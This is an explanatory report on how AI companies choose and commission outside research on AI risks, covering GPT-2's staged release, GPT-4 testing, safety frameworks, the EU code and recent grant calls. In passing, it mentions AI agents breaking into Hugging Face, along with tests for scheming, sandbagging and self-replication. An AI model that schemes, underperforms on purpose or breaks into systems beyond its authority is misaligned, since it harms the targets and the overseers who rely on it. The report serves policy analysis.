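# Commissioning External Research on AI Risks: How Companies Choose What to Study and Use What They Learn

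## What commissioned AI risk research is and how the practice began

Before releasing its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI contracted outside cybersecurity experts to test whether the model could help an attacker find and exploit software flaws. The experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough for the model to process at once, but that it did poorly at building working attacks from them. OpenAI reported these findings in its *GPT-4 System Card*, along with its response to this kind of misuse, which was to train its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and to expand its monitoring.

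In commissioned AI risk research, people outside an AI company study harms its systems may cause, and the company pays for the work or supports it with model access, computing credits or data. Some companies hire specialists directly. Others issue a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply for funding that states topics, amounts and selection criteria.

Unlike commissioned research, internal research is done by the company's own employees. In 2019, for example, OpenAI's staff built a program that recognised text from its GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. In government testing, a public body chooses the questions. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* reports that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes evaluated the company's o1-preview and o1 models in this way. Government testers, like commissioned researchers, depend on the company for access, but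 they work for the state. A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a qualifying flaw. Participants choose their own targets, so a bounty can uncover a security flaw in a login page but will not establish whether readers believe machine-written news. A third-party assessment is a test or review of a model, or of a company's safety claims, by an outside organisation. It counts as commissioned research when the company pays for it or opens the model for it.

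### Why a company pays outsiders

The most obvious reason companies commission outside research is that they lack the expertise themselves. Few software companies employ specialists in terrorist propaganda, for example. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that accompanied GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible misusers by skill and concluded that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting the most capable, such as state-sponsored groups. OpenAI supported outside research centres instead. For GPT-4, the company engaged more than 50 experts in fields from nuclear risk to law. One tester connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature, planning syntheses and checking suppliers, and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. This search was harmless, but the same tools might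 have found substitutes for a dangerous compound.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiring experts this way introduces bias. Most of its testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the way it found them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms were already thinking about.

Outsiders can also check the company's own judgement, since people who have spent years on a model have reasons to interpret ambiguous results favourably. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's work with METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour, as an additional layer of validation. The value of this check depends on how much access the testers have. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective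 at this. But the centre could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement of the released model would need experiments with that version and with fine-tuning.

Companies also commission outside research for credibility, since a seller's assurance that its product is safe carries little weight alone. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists verifying safety claims as one use of outside evaluation. This works only if the evaluators are free to report bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to foundation models, the large models that others build on, so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering findings.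 When OpenAI later had GPT-4 tested, it still chose the testers itself.

Governments supply the remaining motive. In 2023 they asked companies for outside scrutiny; legislators have since turned part of the request into law.

### Four terms

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and covers dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. As OpenAI described its rules in April 2025, a model rated "High" needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" needed them before the company developed it further.

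A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for o1, for example, includes Apollo's tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. OpenAI's outside testers looked for uplift by comparing GPT-4 with existing tools for email fraud. They found GPT-4 weak at identifying targets but effective at drafting realistic messages once they gave it background on the victim.

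A commissioned study might measure uplift, and the company uses a threshold set in advance to decide how to respond to the result. OpenAI had no framework of such thresholds when it released GPT-2 or GPT-4, so those cases show how the practice began but are not a guide to current procedure.

### GPT-2 and its partner institutions, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had built four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger versions tended to write more coherently. At first the company published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the others to produce fake news, impersonate someone by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest in steps over nine months and used the time between releases for research, some in-house and some with four partners.

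According to Solaiman and colleagues, the outside researchers received a copy of GPT-2 under a non-commercial agreement, access to a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon was developing prompts that expose bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model on specialised material. The report on the final release includes findings only from Cornell and Middlebury.

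Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested hand-picked samples. They had GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* article and kept the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers judged the samples from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They judged samples from the two larger models credible around 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles.

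Hand-picking flatters a model, so the follow-up did without it. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program stripped out stray matter such as advertisements. About 200 respondents per model, whom the researchers found through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

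| Model size (parameters) | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although the researchers presumed it would have been with more respondents. OpenAI had already published the smaller of the two, with 774 million parameters, in August, so the result suggested that releasing the largest would add little to what a propagandist could already do. But the evidence was narrow, because every story was generated from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The free-text answers were less reassuring, since many respondents noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

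Middlebury's findings were more worrying. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist) and generated about 50 texts from each resulting model. They had no good direct measure of ideology, so they compared characteristic vocabulary and ran a program that sorts texts by topic. The outputs mostly clustered by ideology and used the vocabulary of their sources, with lapses; the white-supremacist model once produced text arguing against Christianity. The team also tested GROVER, a detector of machine-written news, and its accuracy fell steeply on the fine-tuned models' output, though the sample was small. They concluded that real-time detection of fake extremist text "remains unrealistic". But because GROVER almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, they thought an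 analyst would have grounds for suspicion if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a single network.

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019, along with the code for its own detector. It cited beneficial uses, the research on detection and bias, and the scarcity of planned misuse on the forums it had monitored. It is hard to say how much the partners influenced the decision. Cornell's findings supported release, while Middlebury's gave reason for caution. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because students elsewhere had already replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would not stop a motivated actor from doing the same. They also said that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for principled frameworks for such decisions.

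*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release provoked debate and that people continued to recommend the tactic. It also says that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, which is a warning for anyone planning a commission around a launch date.

### The GPT-4 forecasters, 2022–2023

OpenAI commissioned advice on the timing of GPT-4's release. It worried that the launch might set off a race among developers, which might lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful systems sooner. OpenAI called this acceleration risk. It recruited expert forecasters, whom it defined by their record in forecasting competitions, and had them predict how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way it sold access would affect concrete indicators of that risk.

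The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, without the extra delay. It did give concern about acceleration as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. The company was doubtful about quieter publicity because it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement can achieve little when the public can easily use the new abilities.

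This was a harder test of a commission than GPT-2, because the advice ran against the company's commercial interest. The advice was also easier to set aside. The system card gives the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, and OpenAI described its forecasting method as experimental. A reader cannot tell whether the company passed up a large reduction in risk or a trivial one, and the card gives no reason for declining the longer delay. Outsiders could have judged the decision if OpenAI had published the estimated effect and its reason.

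### From practice to public promise, 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). One of the eight commitments covered internal and external red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, in areas that included biological and cyber risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Another gave priority to research on the societal risks of AI (KTVZ, *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*). The companies had now told a government they would do what OpenAI had done at its own discretion in 2019.

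The UK government followed in October, shortly before it hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It published a list of nine safety processes for developers of the most capable models and tied six of them to the July commitments. One bore the heading "Prioritising Research on Risks Posed by AI". Under it the UK government asked companies to do four things:

- conduct research that advances AI safety;
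- build tools that defend against harms from their own systems;
- work with external researchers on downstream effects, such as those on employment and misinformation;
- publish the results, except where publication might cause harm.

The argument for the heading was that companies control access to the models, data and computing power that outsiders need to study the risks. The list therefore included fair access for researchers, and advice that companies not withhold access because of past or expected criticism.

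Six companies published safety policies for the summit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that the Alignment Research Center and a Stanford University benchmarking project had evaluated its systems. It also reported that it had contracted a third party to examine misuse relevant to national security, but it gave no findings from that contract.

None of this was binding. The UK list was explicitly a reference, not a mandate, and its section on research set no budget or deadline. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, welcomed the American commitments as a valuable first step in the institute's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but said they had to lead to binding regulation. Reporting on the promises was also up to the companies. OpenAI's February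 2025 update listed a network of outside testers, grants to security researchers and a $10 million AI Safety Fund shared with other developers, but did not identify any release or product decision that the funded research had changed.

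## Choosing which risks to study

The 2023 promises committed companies to supporting research on AI risks but left each company to decide which ones. A company that funds a weak study can pay for a better one later, but if it never funds work on a risk, it has no findings, and its staff may take the lack of bad news as a sign that the risk is small.

Topics come from six main sources: the thresholds in a company's safety framework, data on how people use its products, incidents and lawsuits, expert advice, legal duties, and applicants' ideas. Most calls for proposals draw on several.

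### Where topics come from

A company that has promised extra safeguards at a capability threshold needs a test that shows when a model has reached it, and it can pay outsiders to build one. In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* (July 2024), Anthropic asked for tests tied to its AI Safety Levels, the steps in its safety framework. For cybersecurity, it wanted to know whether a model could find flaws, write working attacks and move through a network as sophisticated hackers do. It said that existing tests were often too simple or had solutions available online. Thresholds direct money to dangers that could delay a release, but they are a poor guide to harms that build up slowly among ordinary users, such as loneliness, for which OpenAI's framework has no threshold.

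Usage data covers ordinary users better. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), teenagers use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break. A funder can use such figures to see how common a pattern is. But averages hide the users most at risk, and a small percentage can be a lot of people. Nearly 1.2 million teenagers used one of ChatGPT's study tools in a single week, and 1% of that group is nearly 12,000. OpenAI also reported that over 80% of the teenagers who had these very long sessions had asked for help with learning at least once, but that figure doesn't show what else they talked about.

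Usage data is also of little help in judging whether a safeguard works in the rare conversation where it matters. On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published results from more than a dozen test accounts. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, alerts to parents came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that many tests may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough and that none produced a timely alert.

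Incidents and lawsuits identify harms that have already happened, often in detail that no survey would provide. They are more likely to reveal harms with an identifiable victim and a cause that a lawyer can argue in court. They can also reveal events that the company knew about but the public did not. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, whose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If his allegation is even roughly right, a company looking for topics would learn more from its own incident records than from the press.

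Experts can point to risks that have not yet hurt anyone. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, opened a fund for research on large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners and deal with one another. Its partners are Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British public research agency. The topics, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, came from three papers:

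- Google DeepMind had argued that very capable AI might emerge from networks of less capable systems.
- ARIA had argued that agents will need secure ways to make contracts with each other.
- The foundation itself had warned that interacting agents might collude, come into conflict or destabilise one another.

All three papers came from the fund's own backers. Choosing experts also means choosing topics. OpenAI admitted, for example, that its way of finding GPT-4 testers favoured familiar risks.

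The law requires companies to examine certain risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the new Californian and EU rules. But legislators can name only the risks they know of when they write the law, and a company might do only what the law requires.

Applicants can suggest topics that nobody at the company has thought of. OpenAI (2025) listed nine example topics in its December 2025 call on mental health and told applicants they could propose others. Several of the examples required knowledge that software engineers rarely have, such as how the language of delusion varies between cultures. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 entries. The budget was $2 million and the largest award $100,000, so if every award had been the maximum, OpenAI could have funded 20 projects,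 fewer than one entry in 50. An open call produces many ideas, but a panel picks a few of them, and in this case the panel consisted of OpenAI's researchers and experts.

### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

OpenAI sorts the most serious risks by a written procedure in its Preparedness Framework. The second version, from April 2025, remains in use. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, that November, it still rated the model "Critical" on the existing scale, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these steps:

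1. Collect evidence from the company's own research. Where appropriate, add the views of academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, and take account of legal requirements.
2. Judge whether a capability creates a real risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines this as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
3. Check the risk against five criteria:
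   - *Plausible*: someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to the harm.
   - *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm.
   - *Severe*: a credible scenario reaches the level of harm in step 2.
   - *Net new*: nobody could cause the harm on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
   - *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it.
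4. If the risk meets all five, make it a Tracked Category, with a written threat model, thresholds and tests. If it does not but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI may make it a Research Category and prepare for it.
5. Review the categories periodically, or when significant new information appears.

The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

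The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework split the former "model autonomy" category into three parts. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because it has separate tests for it and considers a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration of AI research a plausible new risk that might be irreversible. It moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to the research list because it did not think its threat models for them were mature enough.

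The research list is more useful to anyone planning a commission. Tracked risks already have tests, though they may need better ones. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and measurements for the risks on the research list, in-house or with partners, and to publishing summaries where it can. For example, an outside team that found a way to measure sandbagging would fill a gap the company has already admitted.

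Two of the criteria can exclude serious risks. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, might harm a great many people, but it grows slowly, a company could remedy it at many points, and there is no agreed way to measure it. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers harms that don't meet the framework's criteria, and its grants on mental health fit that description. But OpenAI has no standing commitment to develop tests for a risk that is on neither list.

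Persuasion is one such risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it outside the framework. OpenAI planned to handle it instead through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk.

The procedure also depends on the people who run it. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations on safeguards. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the team was disbanded, someone else would have to notice when a risk on the research list had become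 serious enough to track.

### How the EU code identifies risks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI begins with a wider set of harms. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and they may show this in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is for developers whose models pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale that comes from the most capable models. It sets out the following steps:

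1. List the risks that could stem from the model under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The evidence should include general sources such as published research and past incidents, information about this model and similar ones, and anything relevant from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel.
2. Analyse the nature of each risk, such as how fast it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. Analyse its sources too, including the model's abilities, its tendencies and the way people can use it.
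3. Decide from this analysis which risks are systemic.
4. Add four risks whatever the analysis shows: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
5. Write scenarios that describe how each identified risk could lead to harm.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and repeat the whole process until every risk is acceptable. The developer must do this whenever it faces a major deployment decision, such as bringing a new model to the EU market.

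OpenAI's criteria would exclude a slow harm to mental health at step 3. Under the EU code, the same harm is on the first list, under public health, and the developer has to do some analysis before deciding that it is not systemic. The developer still makes that decision, so the wider list guarantees little beyond this analysis. The four compulsory risks constrain developers more. OpenAI's own criteria had excluded persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation because that document follows the legal requirements.

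Both procedures produce a list of risks. Before a company can commission a study, someone has to turn a risk on that list into a question that outside researchers can answer. The scenarios in the EU code help. "Harmful manipulation" is too broad to fund, but researchers given a scenario in which a chatbot gradually shifts the views of undecided voters have an idea of whom to recruit and what to measure.

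### The current calls

Anthropic's 2024 call covered a wide range of subjects, from cyberattacks to multilingual tests to tools for experts who cannot program. Recent calls are narrower, and most cover mainly one subject.

Two of the funding programs are about people's emotional lives. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) invites work on users aged 13 to 17. Anthropic pays for open-source tests of how AI models affect their users' wellbeing, because wellbeing is hard to judge from a single answer. For example, advice on diet and exercise may suit one user but endanger another who mentioned an eating disorder earlier in the conversation.

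Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) covers research on what governments and employers could do about AI's economic effects. One suggestion is a "fire drill", in which a US state rapidly expands a training scheme to test whether the scheme could cope with mass job displacement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers computing credits for work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. One research question is whether further training can improve a model's skill at defending computers more than its skill at attacking them. The selection criteria are in the company's *Safety Research Grants*. The table also includes the multi-agent fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes its funding and research areas.

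| Call | Date | Topics | Total and award size | What the funder looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mental health | December 2025 | Distress across cultures and languages, tone towards young people, stigma, eating disorders, grief | Up to $2 million; $5,000–$100,000 each | Datasets, tests or insights that can inform safety work; teams that combine technical researchers with mental health experts or people with lived experience |
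| Cooperative AI Foundation, with Google DeepMind and others, multi-agent safety | June 2026 | Test environments, behaviour of agent networks, identity and reputation systems, oversight | Up to $10 million; up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1 million | Foundational research on problems that the market will leave unsolved |
| Anthropic, the economy | July 2026 | Workplaces, retraining, income support, workers' stakes in growth, public investment | $200 million; mostly $5–30 million each, none below $1 million | Ambitious trials and pilots run by institutions, with findings shared along the way |
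| Anthropic, wellbeing | August 2026 | Tests of how models respond in emotional conversations | $5 million; award size not announced | Clear pass marks, clinical experts, checks for both harmful help and needless refusal, realistic long conversations, graders validated against experts |
| Thinking Machines Lab, open-weight models | August 2026 | Safeguards that survive retraining, filters for hazardous data, side effects of fine-tuning, worst-case risk | Up to $50,000 in computing credits each | Relevance, feasibility, valid measurement, simplicity and generality |
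| OpenAI, teenagers | September 2026 | Emotional and social development, patterns of use, safeguards | $5 million; up to $1 million each | Ten criteria, including rigour, actionability, ethics and independence; possible preference for work on ChatGPT |

The table leaves out the jointly financed AI Safety Fund and any programmes at Microsoft, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. OpenAI has also kept adding money for work on young people. In November 2026, it pledged $2 million to an international research network that is developing shared ways to measure AI's effects on children (*Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*).

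Anthropic's economic fund accounts for about nine-tenths of the cash in the table, partly because it pays for a different kind of research. Giving people an income for several years costs far more than writing a test for a chatbot, so budgets are a poor guide to how seriously a company takes each risk.

### Criteria that steer the topics

The size of an award limits which questions researchers can study. Anthropic does not directly fund economic projects below $1 million, because it found that managing many small grants was hard to scale. This minimum suits large trials but rules out smaller projects, such as a historian's study of earlier waves of automation, unless they are part of a bigger one. OpenAI's mental health awards had the opposite limitation, since a grant of $100,000 can pay for a set of test conversations but is unlikely to cover a study that follows patients for years.

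The kind of output a funder wants also limits what gets studied. Anthropic's wellbeing call funds tests of models, so a proposal to find out whether heavy users become lonelier would not fit, however good it was.

The economic agenda also limits researchers to certain kinds of answer. Its topics come largely from Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, a set of policy proposals the company published in June 2026. Researchers can examine retraining, income support and even taxes on computing power, which Anthropic might have to pay. But none of the five priorities covers whether slower deployment would reduce the harm to workers. Anthropic does accept ambitious proposals outside its priorities, so an applicant could still propose studying that question, but with a lower chance of funding.

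OpenAI's call for research on teenagers steers applicants most explicitly. The company may prefer research that involves ChatGPT. It scores proposals on whether they address a topic "relevant to current public discourse on AI", how much they add to existing evidence, and how well they complement its internal research agenda.

There is a reasonable case for each of these. OpenAI can fix faults in ChatGPT but not in a competitor's chatbot. Favoring studies of the funder's own product also makes findings that embarrass the funder more likely. Choosing projects that fit the internal agenda may prevent duplication, since OpenAI's staff know about their own unpublished results. It might also direct money to neglected questions, if reviewers take "complement" to mean work that the company is not doing itself.

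But the reviewers could equally take it to mean work that supports what the company is already doing, and applicants cannot tell which because they cannot see the agenda. A preference for ChatGPT also leaves fewer comparisons between products, which parents and regulators would need to tell a problem with chatbots in general from a problem with one company's design. Public discourse about a harm usually begins after someone has suffered it, so a proposal about something nobody has yet noticed would score poorly on that criterion even if it was the best one submitted.

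Timing also limits which questions the research can answer. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) points out that OpenAI invited research on teenagers three weeks after it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a restricted version in which it places users it believes to be under 18. The funded research will therefore come too late to inform the decision to launch the product, although it can still show how the product should change. SmarterArticles is partly impressed by another of the criteria, which rewards projects that can produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. That criterion may protect the honesty of funded studies, but a proposal on an unwelcome subject can still lose marks under the other nine.

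OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing how many applications it received on each topic and how many it funded. For example, if a fifth of the applications were for comparing products and OpenAI funded none of them, the preference for ChatGPT would probably be the reason. A company could also reserve part of its budget for topics outside its list and have outsiders choose which of them to fund.

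### Did the calls come before the harm?

One way to judge a company's choice of topics is to compare the date of each call with the date of the first well-documented harm or lawsuit on the same subject. The table below includes the topic of automated cyberattacks from Anthropic's 2024 call.

| Call | Date | First documented harm or lawsuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | July 2024 | August 2025: Anthropic reports that a criminal used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations and extort them | 13 months before |
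| OpenAI, mental health | December 2025 | March 2023: Belgian press reports a man's suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot | 2 years 9 months after |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, multi-agent safety | June 2026 | July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 1 month before |
| Anthropic, the economy | July 2026 | No single datable event | No result |
| Anthropic, wellbeing | August 2026 | March 2023: the Belgian case | 3 years 5 months after |
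| Thinking Machines Lab, open-weight models | August 2026 | July 2023: a security firm describes WormGPT, a tool for criminals reportedly built on an open-weight model | 3 years 1 month after |
| OpenAI, teenagers | September 2026 | October 2024: a mother sues Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her 14-year-old son's suicide | 1 year 11 months after |

The two early calls for research grew out of safety thresholds and expert theories, while those on users' emotional lives all came late. OpenAI opened its call on mental health just over three months after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company in August 2025. That timing is what one would expect if the lawsuit prompted the call, though it doesn't prove that it did.

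Some of these results need qualification. The multi-agent fund covers agents with different owners, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so the attack only partly matched the harm the fund's backers had foreseen. Thinking Machines had only recently released open-weight models of its own and could hardly have funded such work in 2023. The test also leaves out research inside the companies. For example, OpenAI published a study of emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025, before the Raine family sued.

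In its July 2024 call, Anthropic also asked for tests of dependence, attachment and psychological influence, as part of a single item on societal impacts. That was three months before the lawsuit against Character.AI. So someone at Anthropic had recognised the risk in time, but the company took another two years to open a call devoted to it. A better way of finding topics would not have helped much in this case, because Anthropic already had the topic and ranked it below others.

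A company can run the same test on itself. It would list the harms that lawsuits and incidents have revealed in the past few years, then look for the earliest mention of each in internal documents, experts' memos and rejected applications. If most of the harms had been raised beforehand, the problem is how the company sets priorities. If not, the company needs other sources of topics.

### What company research neglects

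The research on neglected topics mostly examines papers by the companies' own staff rather than work they commission. It is still useful because a company that favours projects close to its internal agenda will tend to neglect the same topics in the research it commissions.

Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on three subjects: multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and models that researchers deliberately misalign to study misalignment. They did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on these subjects, and concluded that progress might be slow without funding from governments, charities or universities. The multi-agent fund fits that prediction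 fairly well, since Google DeepMind joined it alongside a charity, a philanthropic funder and a public agency.

Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) looked at a broader set of harms in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. Over time, the companies concentrated more on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study found research gaps in medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, factual errors and copyright. Both studies count published papers, so they miss anything a company investigated but didn't publish.

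Since then, the calls on mental health, teenagers and wellbeing have funded work on part of this list, particularly the effects of persuasive and addictive features. Other parts still get little funding. None of the six recent calls makes political persuasion or misinformation a main topic, even though the EU code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

None of the calls is about copyright either, and a lack of warning is a less likely explanation here, because authors, artists and newspapers have been suing AI companies since 2023. Lawsuits may have prompted the calls on mental health, so litigation alone does not stop companies from commissioning research on a subject. Companies may avoid copyright because a study of how much copyrighted text a model can reproduce would give the plaintiffs evidence, whereas a study of distressed users can also help the company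 fix its product.

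## Choosing the form of the commission and who does the work

Once a company has a question, it has to decide how to commission the research, and the options differ mainly in how much access they give researchers. A psychologist studying how teenagers use ChatGPT can work with the public product, but someone checking whether an unreleased model has tried to evade its developers' controls needs records that only the company holds. Companies usually give greater access to fewer people and attach more conditions to it.

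The table lists eight forms in rough order of access. Companies rarely publish what they pay for tests and reviews.

| Form | Typical cost and length | Access | Question it suits | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing credits | Up to $50,000 in credits; researchers set the pace | Public or open-weight models | Technical experiments by teams that already have salaries | No money for staff or participants |
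| Open grants | $5,000 to $30 million; months to years | Usually the public product | Effects on people and institutions | Results come after the decision |
| Pooled funds | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per project; a year or more from call to results | Usually released models | Problems that several companies share | Slow awards, and no company has to act on the findings |
| Fellowships | Stipend and computing budget; four to six months | Mostly public models, plus a mentor on the company's staff | Open-ended technical questions | Projects stay close to the mentors' interests |
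| Contracted tests | Fee or credits; usually weeks | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Testing starts too late |
| Methodology reviews | Fee or unpaid; several weeks | The company's methods and results, sometimes its staff | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Reviewers inherit the company's blind spots |
| Expert probing | Specialists' time; short sessions | Models without safeguards | Whether the model's help is useful in realistic work | Small panels have to guess how a novice would fare |
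| Embedded assessors | Office space, computing and much staff time; six weeks or longer | Internal models, records and staff | How the company trains, monitors and uses its models | The company narrows the scope |

### Credits and open grants

Credits are the easiest form of commission to run. They suit a university group that needs computing power to retrain an open-weight model, as in Thinking Machines Lab's programme. But researchers can't use them to pay clinicians or participants, so a company that offers only credits will get few studies of people. If many researchers leave their credits unspent, the company has probably offered the wrong kind of support.

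An open grant can cover a study's costs while the researchers stay in their own institutions, but it rarely gives them access to more than the public product. A team studying whether late-night chatbot use harms teenagers' sleep would have to rely on what the teenagers remember, unless the company also shared usage records. Grants are also slow. A two-year study of one model's answers may end after the company has retired the model, so long grants are better for questions that will outlast it, such as how people become dependent on chatbots.

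### The AI Safety Fund

In a pooled fund, several backers contribute money and an administrator awards it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported one such fund, the AI Safety Fund, from its start in October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the other backers were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Together they put in more than $10 million.

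The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. In its first round of grants, in April 2024, the fund paid researchers it had approached to develop new ways to evaluate the abilities and risks of the most capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says that projects had to study model versions already in use. Grantees could therefore find faults in a product but not advise on whether to launch it.

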